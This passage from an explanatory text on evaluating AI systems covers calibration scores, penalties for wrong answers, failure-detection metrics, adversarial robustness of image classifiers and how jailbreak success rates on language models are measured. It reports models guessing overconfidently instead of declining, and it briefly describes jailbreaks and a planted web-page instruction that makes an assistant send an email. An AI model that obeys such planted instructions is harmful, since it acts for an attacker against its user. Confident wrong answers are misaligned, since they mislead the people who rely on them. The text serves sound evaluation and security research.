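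Matta and colleagues stress that calibration is a property of a score and a dataset together, so the choice of questions matters too. If System A had answered all five geography questions correctly but only one of five biology questions, its overall ECE would still be 0, even though its confidence would be 40 points too low for geography and 40 points too high for biology. In the extreme case Matta and colleagues give, any confidence above 0 is too high on the questions a system gets wrong, however good its overall ECE is.

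A hard test can make a model look badly calibrated for the same reason. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), all reported models had accuracy below 30% on it at a time when most had calibration errors above 70%. A model that gives every answer 95% confidence has a calibration error of 75 points on a test where it gets 20% right, and no calibration error on a test where it gets 95% right.

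Kalai and colleagues also argue that calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that gave every answer 0% confidence would have no calibration error if all its answers were wrong, and the maximum error if they were all correct. The 0% score might still warn users about the wrong answers, but many people ignore such warnings, and a system could have withheld those answers instead.

### Scores that penalize wrong answers

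Besides grading the confidence score itself, a tester can grade what the system does with its confidence, by letting it decline to answer. Scoring by ordinary accuracy gives the system no reason to decline. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, which is higher than the 0 for declining.

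Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that appear on widely used leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that a reply that admits ignorance could get a lower grade than a helpful one with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, so the scoring can favor guessing throughout development.

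The remedy is a penalty for wrong answers, an idea that some school exams have long used. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose L points, and a refusal earn 0. A system that has a probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L

Answering is better than declining when this is above 0, which happens when p > L/(1 + L). If the tester wants a system to answer only when p is above a threshold t, the penalty has to satisfy t = L/(1 + L). Solving for L gives

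L = t/(1 − t)

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, proposed adding this rule to the instructions for each question. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. The 2025 version lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3, which is the value in the 2026 version.

The same incentive can be given as a reward for declining to answer. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and declining t, a system should again answer only when p is above t. Subtracting t from these scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version. Kalai and colleagues used the reward in their main experiment because it is easier to understand. If declining earns 75% credit, a guess is worth making only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

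The penalty determines which of the two ten-answer systems is better. Suppose each one answers only when its confidence is above t:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | System A, average score | System B, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0 | −3.00 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0 | 0.60 |

At 0.75 and 0.90, System A declines every question, while System B answers them all and is penalized for its four errors. At 0.95, System B declines only the four questions it would get wrong.

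The reward version also has an exact link to the Brier score. As t varies from 0 to 1, a system answers when t is below its confidence c, earning y, and declines when t is above c, earning t. Its average over all thresholds is cy + (1 − c²)/2. Because y is 0 or 1, this equals ½[1 + y − (c − y)²]. Averaged over all the questions, that becomes

½ × (1 + accuracy − Brier score)

This comes to 0.68 for System A and 0.63 for System B. If two systems are equally accurate, the one with the lower Brier score does better on average across all thresholds. But the right threshold for a user depends on how harmful errors are to them, and at a threshold of 0.95 the system with the worse Brier score is the better choice.

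### Whether the penalty should be stated

Kalai and colleagues argue that questions should state the penalty for a wrong answer, an approach they call an open rubric. If a test hides the penalty, a cautious model may score lower than a bolder one simply because it answered as if the penalty were different. Stating the penalty also makes it possible to test whether a model declines more often when the penalty is higher.

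On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly when the instructions stated no scoring rule. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about 0.08. When the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test therefore came from declining more questions, not from being less able to answer them.

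In their main experiment, the researchers asked whether different scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice, then judges whether its answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer; otherwise it declines to answer. The table shows average scores without and with the safeguard.

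| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

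The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy when the rule was not stated, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. Judging from the figures, it cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of the questions but lowered its accuracy by ten points.

The evidence for stating the rule is weaker than the evidence for having a penalty. With a penalty of 1, all four models already scored better with the safeguard, even when they weren't told about the penalty. The gain in accuracy with a stated rule also came from a different procedure, in which the model was instructed never to decline and picked the better of its two answers instead. But stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22 without any safeguard, which suggests that the models could adjust their caution when they were given the rule.

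The four models didn't adjust enough to the stated penalties for wrong answers. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below 0 without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question. This is evidence of overconfidence that doesn't require a model to report its confidence as a number.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell an assistant how serious a mistake would be. A test with a stated penalty therefore measures how well a model follows a rule that is usually missing in practice. A test without one could measure whether the model adjusts its caution to the stakes without being told them, for example by being more careful about an elevator's capacity than about an acronym's meaning, but testers would have to agree on how serious each kind of error is. The scheme also does not account for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1998", which may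 be more useful than a flat assertion or a refusal.

### Current benchmarks with a penalty

Some current tests do penalize wrong answers, usually by one point. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, whose "net score" adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. By the formula above, this score rewards guessing whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold may suit a trivia game but is too low for medical advice.

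AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, uses the same penalty. Its index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0. In the company's latest results, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67.

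That model also has the highest accuracy, 79%. The gap between 79 and 67 implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, and the other 9% or so counted as neither right nor wrong. With the same answers and a penalty of 9, it would score about −29. A model that knew about the larger penalty might decline more questions, so −29 isn't a prediction, but the drop shows how much a high index depends on the mild penalty.

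The model with the highest accuracy doesn't always have the highest index. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but an index of only 20, which implies that about 37% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest index, 33. Its accuracy was no higher than 56%, so at most about 23% of its answers were wrong.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate. Like the one in MedMemoryBench, it divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, so a model can lower it by declining more often. In another set of its results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, while GPT-6 Astra had the highest index score, 44. In the latest results, the figures for Claude Fable 5.2 imply a rate above 50%, because it gave more wrong answers than refusals on the few questions it didn't get right.

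### A common protocol for detecting failures

Image classification researchers tried to unify several kinds of confidence test before similar efforts for language models. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger et al., 2023) argued that researchers in three areas were working on the same practical problem, finding a classifier's failures, but used tests that made their results hard to compare.

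- Error detection looks for wrong labels, usually on images similar to the training images.
- Out-of-distribution detection looks for images unlike the training images, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly.
- Selective classification lets the classifier decline, and measures the errors that remain.

Out-of-distribution tests and error detection tests can reward opposite behavior. If a classifier trained on photographs correctly labels a sketch of a dog, the out-of-distribution test rewards low confidence because the sketch is unfamiliar, while the error detection test rewards high confidence because the label is right. High confidence is more useful to someone who relies on the label.

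The common protocol records whether the classifier got each image wrong. It covers ordinary images, corrupted ones and images from unfamiliar classes, where any label the classifier gives is wrong. Its main metric is AURC, which reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well the confidence scores rank its errors. Accuracy has to count because some methods change how the classifier is trained and can make it less accurate. If the extra mistakes are easy to spot, AUROC, which measures only the ranking, could rise even though the system has become worse.

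Jaeger and colleagues compared the methods under this protocol and found that a simple baseline, which Hendrycks and Gimpel had tested in 2016, performed best overall. It uses the probability of the classifier's chosen label as the confidence score. More elaborate methods had looked better partly because researchers had tested them on only some kinds of failure.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub et al., 2024) identifies a flaw in AURC. Risk is the share of wrong answers among those the system accepts, so a single error has a very large effect when the system accepts very few answers. Suppose a system makes one error in ten answers. If the error has the lowest confidence, the AURC is 0.01. Moving the error up five places in the confidence ranking, to fifth, raises the AURC by 0.07. Moving it up four more, to first, adds another 0.21.

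They proposed dividing the accepted errors by all the questions rather than only the accepted ones. The area under the resulting curve, called AUGRC, is the average share of all questions that would get an undetected wrong answer. In the same example, each place the error moves up adds 0.01 to the AUGRC.

AUGRC also has a simple interpretation. Draw two answers at random. The metric is the chance that the first is wrong and has higher confidence than the second, with ties counting as half. The second answer is either right or wrong, so if a is the accuracy,

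AUGRC = a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC) + ½(1 − a)²

AUGRC depends on both accuracy and ranking. A classifier with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80 has an AUGRC of 0.023. One with 70% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85 has an AUGRC of about 0.077, more than three times as high, despite its better ranking. For the ten-answer systems, the formula gives 0.20 for System A and 0.08 for System B.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets and found that switching to AUGRC substantially changed how the methods ranked on five of them. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the use. AUGRC counts every undetected error equally, which suits comparing methods across all thresholds. A hospital that plans to automate only the most certain 5% of its cases has good reason to care more about errors among those cases, and it would learn more from the risk at 5% coverage than from either area.

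Rabanser instead measures how far a system falls short of perfect ranking. If a system has accuracy a and answers a share c of the questions, the best possible accuracy on those answers is a/c, or 100% if c is smaller than a. At 80% coverage, a system with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by dropping only wrong answers. System B does this, while System A stays at 60%, 15 points below the best possible accuracy. Rabanser divides such gaps into five sources of error, including poor ranking, so that a developer can see whether to improve the confidence score or the classifier.

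Applying the common protocol to language models would require deciding how to count refusals. An image classifier normally labels every image, so its coverage is 100% until someone sets a threshold. A language model may decline to answer before any threshold applies. If a tester removes those refusals, as OpenHalDet does, a model that declines the hardest questions starts with fewer errors to detect. If the tester keeps them as unanswered questions, the model can't reach full coverage, and the area under its curve is no longer measured over the same range as another model's. On the SimpleQA figures, o4-mini's curve would extend to 97% coverage and GPT-5-mini's would stop at 37%.

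## How robustness is measured

Researchers measure robustness by changing the inputs and checking how well performance holds up, whereas the metrics for confidence scores use the test questions unchanged. Anyone who claims a system is robust has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes it should withstand. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on technical standards for the EU's AI Act, calls these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what".

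The choice of performance measure matters because one measure can stay the same while another falls sharply. One of the paper's examples is a filter that selects safe videos for children. The most important measure for this filter is precision, the share of selected videos that are harmless. Suppose the filter selects 100 videos, 98 of them harmless. Given low-quality copies of the same videos, it selects only 50, of which 49 are harmless. Its precision is 98% both times, so by that measure it is robust to poor video quality. But its recall, the share of all harmless videos that it selects, has halved. Parents might accept that drop, but a shop would not accept cameras that began to miss half of all shoplifters.

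Which changes are tested matters just as much. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer detector with six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis detector on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both studies reported AUROC (here, how well the network ranks diseased images above healthy ones) before and after the change. A good result in one study gives little reason to expect a good result in the other, because the attacks test adversarial robustness, while the switch to American patients tests natural robustness, or performance under distribution shift. A complete robustness claim also includes a limit on how far performance can acceptably drop, which should be tighter where mistakes are more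 dangerous.

### Threat models

For deliberate attacks, a threat model defines what a system should be robust to. It specifies what an attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they may use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes threat models in terms of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attacker might want the model to give any wrong label or one particular wrong label. In malware detection, for example, the defender may care only about malicious programs that the model labels harmless.

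For images, researchers usually limit the attacker's capabilities by the size of the change. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a distance and ε is a limit chosen to keep the right label the same. Two distances are common:

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under a limit of 8/255, an attacker may alter every value in the image, but none by more than 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.
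- The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit of 1.0 lets an attacker change one value by 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a random number, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out from the system's outputs. A system that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse doesn't hold.

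A threat model also makes a robustness claim testable. If developers say their classifier withstands ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, one successful attack within that limit refutes the claim. An attack that uses a larger change or a different kind of change doesn't refute it, though it may show that the claim has little practical value.

### Worst-case accuracy

Let Δ be the set of changes the attacker may make. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of image classifiers, define robust accuracy as the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change in Δ. As a formula,

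robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min_{δ ∈ Δ} 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

Here n is the number of images, f(xᵢ + δ) is the label the classifier gives image i after the change δ, and yᵢ is the correct label. The bracket equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. Because of the minimum, an image counts as a failure if even one change δ produces a wrong label.

Suppose a classifier labels all ten of its test images correctly, and a tester permits three changes: darkening, blurring and tilting. Each change makes the classifier mislabel two images, a different two each time. Accuracy is 80% under each change, so the average and the lowest figure for any single change are both 80%. But the classifier labels only four images correctly under all three changes, so its worst-case accuracy is 40%. To measure this, the tester has to find the worst change for each image before averaging over the images. An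 earlier benchmark averaged over attacks instead, which Croce and colleagues list as one of its shortcomings.

Random testing is a poor way to find the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker looking for it might find it quickly.

Checking every permitted change is usually impossible. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny color photographs, have 3,072 pixel values each. If each value can move up or down by up to 8 steps, there are 17 options per value and more than 10^3,700 versions of a single image. Researchers therefore estimate worst-case accuracy by bounding it from above and below. An attack searches for a harmful change, and each success proves that an image is not robust, so the share of images still labeled correctly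 after the attack is an upper bound. A certificate is a proof that no harmful change exists, so the share of images with both a correct label and a certificate is a lower bound.

For example, suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly, an attack fools it on 40 of those, and a certificate covers 30 of the remaining 50. Its worst-case accuracy is between 30% and 50%, because nobody knows whether the other 20 images are robust.

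### Certified accuracy

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to obtain such certificates for large image classifiers. The method builds a "smoothed" classifier around an ordinary one. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the ordinary classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so noisy copies of the altered image look much like noisy copies of the original. If one label wins by a wide margin on the original, a small change can't alter the labels of enough copies to affect the result.

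The margin determines a radius R, and no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the amount of noise, p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, turning 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into 1.28.

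In practice, the procedure has four steps:

1. Label 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Label 100,000 more copies and count how often that label appears.
3. Use the count to calculate p_A, choosing a value low enough to be a valid lower bound with 99.9% confidence, and set p_B to 1 − p_A.
4. If p_A is above 0.5, report the label and the radius, which simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, abstain.

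With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.90, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If p_A rises to 0.99, the radius grows to 1.16.

Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test images that get the right label and a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius (ℓ2) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
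|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognize, so accuracy on unaltered images falls. The certified radii are also minimums, and the procedure itself causes part of the shortfall. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p_A can't go above about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. At a noise level of σ = 0.25, the limit is about 0.95, even if no change could fool the classifier.

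The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the original one, and its formula covers only changes measured by ℓ2 distance. Certification is slow, taking 110 seconds for one ImageNet photograph. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) called randomized smoothing the strongest way to certify robustness but still named computing time as its main weakness. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), certified radii are typically smaller than the largest changes that people can't see. An attacker could therefore go beyond the guarantee without visibly altering the image.

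### Average accuracy under natural variation

Fog and camera blur don't look for a classifier's weak points. For such changes, Croce and colleagues use ordinary accuracy, averaged over several kinds of image damage at several levels of severity. If there are K combinations of kind and severity, and cₖ(xᵢ) is image i after change k,

average accuracy = (1/nK) Σᵢ Σₖ 1[f(cₖ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

In the example with ten images, the average is 80%, twice the worst-case figure. A tester can calculate it exactly because the list of changes is short. But every change on the list counts equally, even though some are more common than others in real conditions. A high average that includes snow is of little use to someone with cameras in a desert. HELM's robustness score falls between the two approaches because it takes the worst result for each input, but over only a few alterations.

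| Measure | Changes covered | How the number can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy under variation | A chosen list, each with equal weight | The list may not match conditions in use |
| Accuracy under attack | Those the attack manages to find | Too high if the attack is weak |
| Certified accuracy | Every change within a radius | Too low if the proof is loose |

Training a classifier to resist attacks usually makes it less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 classifiers from RobustBench. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5% on unaltered images. Suppose the ordinary classifier got every attacked image wrong. The robust one would then give more right answers overall only if attackers altered more than about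 7% of the images. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but the errors an attacker chooses may do the most harm.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

A model's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its accuracy under the strongest possible attack, so it is uninformative if the attack is weak. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because developers have to show that no attack works, but testing can only show that the attacks they tried failed. One successful attack is enough to show that a classifier is not robust, while an attack can fail either because the classifier is robust or because the search was poor.

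Research on image classifiers has repeatedly shown that the two are easy to confuse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at a major machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. An attack on an image classifier normally computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and then changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the error. A defense that obfuscates the gradient makes it useless for this search, but the harmful changes still exist and a modified attack can find them. Under the paper's attacks, four of the seven defenses had 0% accuracy and the others had 5%, 9% and 55%, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Some of these figures are for the defense alone, although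 its designers had proposed combining it with training on adversarial examples.

A gradient can even disappear by accident. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published classifier in which this happened. A classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. This classifier's scores were so large that the chosen label's probability was almost exactly 1, and rounding turned nearly all of the gradient into zeros. The standard attack had no usable gradient to follow, so the classifier looked robust. Dividing all the scores by the same constant restored the gradient without changing any of the classifier's decisions, and gave a much more accurate measurement.

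The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs to defeat the specific defense being tested. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defense papers included such tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defenses, almost all of which their designers had already tested adaptively. The new attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every defense and showed that most added no robustness.

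Many of the designers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defense, without considering how to adapt it to their own. The attacks that succeeded were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues selected the defenses to illustrate a variety of ideas, so the failure of all thirteen isn't an estimate of how many published defenses fail. But it does show that a paper's claim to have tested adaptive attacks isn't enough to establish that its defense is robust.

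Standard test suites were another response. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence and needs no adjustment by the user. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 classifiers, the accuracy was more than 10% lower.

A fixed suite of attacks makes scores comparable, but a designer can tune a defense to pass it, perhaps without meaning to. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses they studied. Croce and Hein accept that AutoAttack is only a minimum test. For RobustBench, Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on every classifier, flag results that look unreliable, invite others to submit adaptive attacks, and publish the lowest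 accuracy anyone has found for each classifier.

They also exclude designs that standard attacks can't test properly, such as classifiers whose answers involve randomness. This would keep the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues out of the main ranking, even though they have a mathematical guarantee. Within these limits, progress has been steady but slow. The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, rose from 66.56% in 2021 to the 75.28% in Bunzel's data.

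### What became harder with language models

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that language models have made robustness harder to define, achieve and measure.

A small change to an image doesn't change its correct label, so researchers can limit attackers to small changes. The same limit works for some language tasks, since a typing error shouldn't change the answer to a factual question. But much of the research concerns models that are supposed to refuse harmful requests. A harmful answer is a failure however the request is worded, so researchers almost always let the attacker use any text.

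The formula for worst-case accuracy stops being useful when its minimum covers every possible text, because a model then fails on a request if even one text produces a harmful answer to it. Two models could both score zero even if one fails constantly and the other fails only after months of expert effort. The formula would also count some harmful outputs as failures even though they tell the user nothing new, such as when a user supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it.

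Telling whether an attack has succeeded is also harder for language models than for image classifiers. A program can compare an image label with the stored one, but deciding whether a paragraph is harmful takes judgment, and researchers usually leave that to another language model. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. If a defense filters outputs with a model similar to the judge, it may score almost perfectly because it removes the outputs the judge would flag, while letting through harmful ones that the judge would also fail to detect. Testers also have to check that the defended model is still useful, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

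Some attacks on assistants are easier to judge. If an attacker plants instructions in a web page to make an assistant send an email, a program can check whether the assistant sent it, but the attacker can still write anything on the page.

A failed attack is even weaker evidence of robustness for language models than for image classifiers. Text can't be changed in tiny steps as pixels can, so gradients are less useful for finding attacks. When Rando and colleagues wrote, the best attacks often came from human experts, so an automated search could miss weaknesses that a person would find. Developers may also update commercial models without notice, so other researchers may not be able to repeat the test.

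The paper discusses several objections to its pessimism. One is that limits on pixel changes were always artificial, and researchers have finally turned to real security problems. Another is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues reply that this may be progress against average attacks rather than the worst ones, and that most models still produce harmful answers under attack. They would like researchers to study narrower problems with precise rules as well. For example, a threat model could limit how much text an attacker may add, much as ε limits pixel changes in image research.

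But progress against average attacks also has practical value. A model that takes a thousand attempts to break is safer than one that takes two, even though both have the same worst case. Testers have to count attempts to measure this difference.

### Attack success rate

Most studies of attacks on language models report an attack success rate. A tester takes n harmful requests, collects up to K responses to each, and has a judge J label every response:

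attack success rate = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[J marks at least one of the K responses to request i as a success]

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading. The rate is usually the share of the attacker's goals that at least one attempt achieves, though the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed.

Even for image classifiers, the rate can have two meanings. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count only images that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack, while others count all images. For the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's data, the attack caused errors on 19.6% of the images the classifier had labeled correctly, but 24.7% of all images in the same test were mislabeled afterward.

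### The number of attempts

The largest differences can come from K. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
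|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A 63% attack success rate could mean that the attack works 63% of the time on a single attempt, or that it nearly always fails on any one attempt but has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. The rate can't be compared with others unless the number of attempts is reported.

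The last column comes from a published comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study used the most promising of 392 responses to each request for its own method, but only a single response for the rival. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two rates.

Putting both rates into the formula corrects for the difference only if every request has the same chance of success. Suppose a tester tests two models with 100 requests each. With model A, every request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer. With model B, one request always gets a harmful answer and the other 99 never do. Both models have an expected success rate of 1% on a single attempt. If the tester makes 100 attempts at each request, model A's rate rises to about 63%, while model B's stays at 1%.

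Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They collected 49 responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate for a single response stayed close to 20% under most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 responses varied considerably. Some settings lowered the chance of success for many requests while raising it slightly above zero for others. These changes hardly affect the average, but they greatly affect the success rate over many attempts.

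An attack's success rate should also be compared with a baseline that uses the same number of attempts. In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent undisguised harmful requests to an older open model from Meta and collected 50 responses to each under one sampling setting. The success rate was 83%. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference is uncertain, but repeated attempts may account for most of the attack's apparent success.

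*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that changing how many responses each attack is allowed per request can reverse the attacks' ranking. The paper compared two attacks on a small open model. When attack A was allowed one response per request and attack B up to 25, A succeeded 32% of the time and B 64%. When both were allowed up to five, A succeeded 66% of the time and B 16%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches that attack B could run, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Attacks allowed the same number of responses can also use different amounts of computing, because some do a lot of it between attempts.

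### The judge and the requests

A judge's mistakes can make two equally safe models look different. Let α be the true success rate. Suppose the judge recognizes a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of the failures. For one response per request, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge labels 80% of the responses correctly for each. The numbers they report imply these error rates:

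| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the judge recognizes | 76% | 90% |
| Failures that the judge wrongly accepts | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks 14 points less safe only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on its responses. A tester therefore needs to know how often the judge marks safe responses as harmful and how often it marks harmful responses as safe, separately for each model and each attack, and not just that it is 80% accurate overall. Judges in one study did make different mistakes on different models. They often mistook a particular safe behavior of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer but rarely made that mistake with other models.

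A judge's mistakes inflate the measured success rate more when each request is attempted many times. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly labels each response harmful with a 1% chance, independently of the others. With 100 responses per request, the measured success rate would be about 63%, because a request counts as a success if the judge labels even one response harmful.

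Nguyen and colleagues measured how much an attack's measured success rate depends on the choice of judge. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the responses with three judges. The first counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, the second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. One attack had a success rate of 96.0% under the phrase check, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the language model. It ranked first of the eight under two judges and last under the other. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely restated the request.

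For another attack, the classifier detected no successes, while the language model gave a success rate of 37.3%. The classifier was therefore not consistently more lenient, and no single correction could convert one judge's rates into the other's.

Both problems appeared together when Nguyen and colleagues made the 50 requests to one model without any attack. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% under the phrase check, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the language model. From their own informal reading, the researchers estimated about 42%. Some of the increase was spurious, because the phrase check accepted incoherent text, but much of it appears to be real. A single refusal was therefore weak evidence that the model would refuse the same request again.

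This study used small models, two of them from 2023. The researchers didn't repeat the full experiment or check the judges against independent human labels. The study's percentages are weak evidence about current commercial systems, but the reasons for the disagreements don't depend on model size.

The choice of requests can also distort the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that another study had used to compare models. Of the ten requests in the category for political activities, they judged that only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's rules prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The earlier study had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for two OpenAI models and treated it as a failure to enforce the rules, even though answering a permitted request is not a failure.

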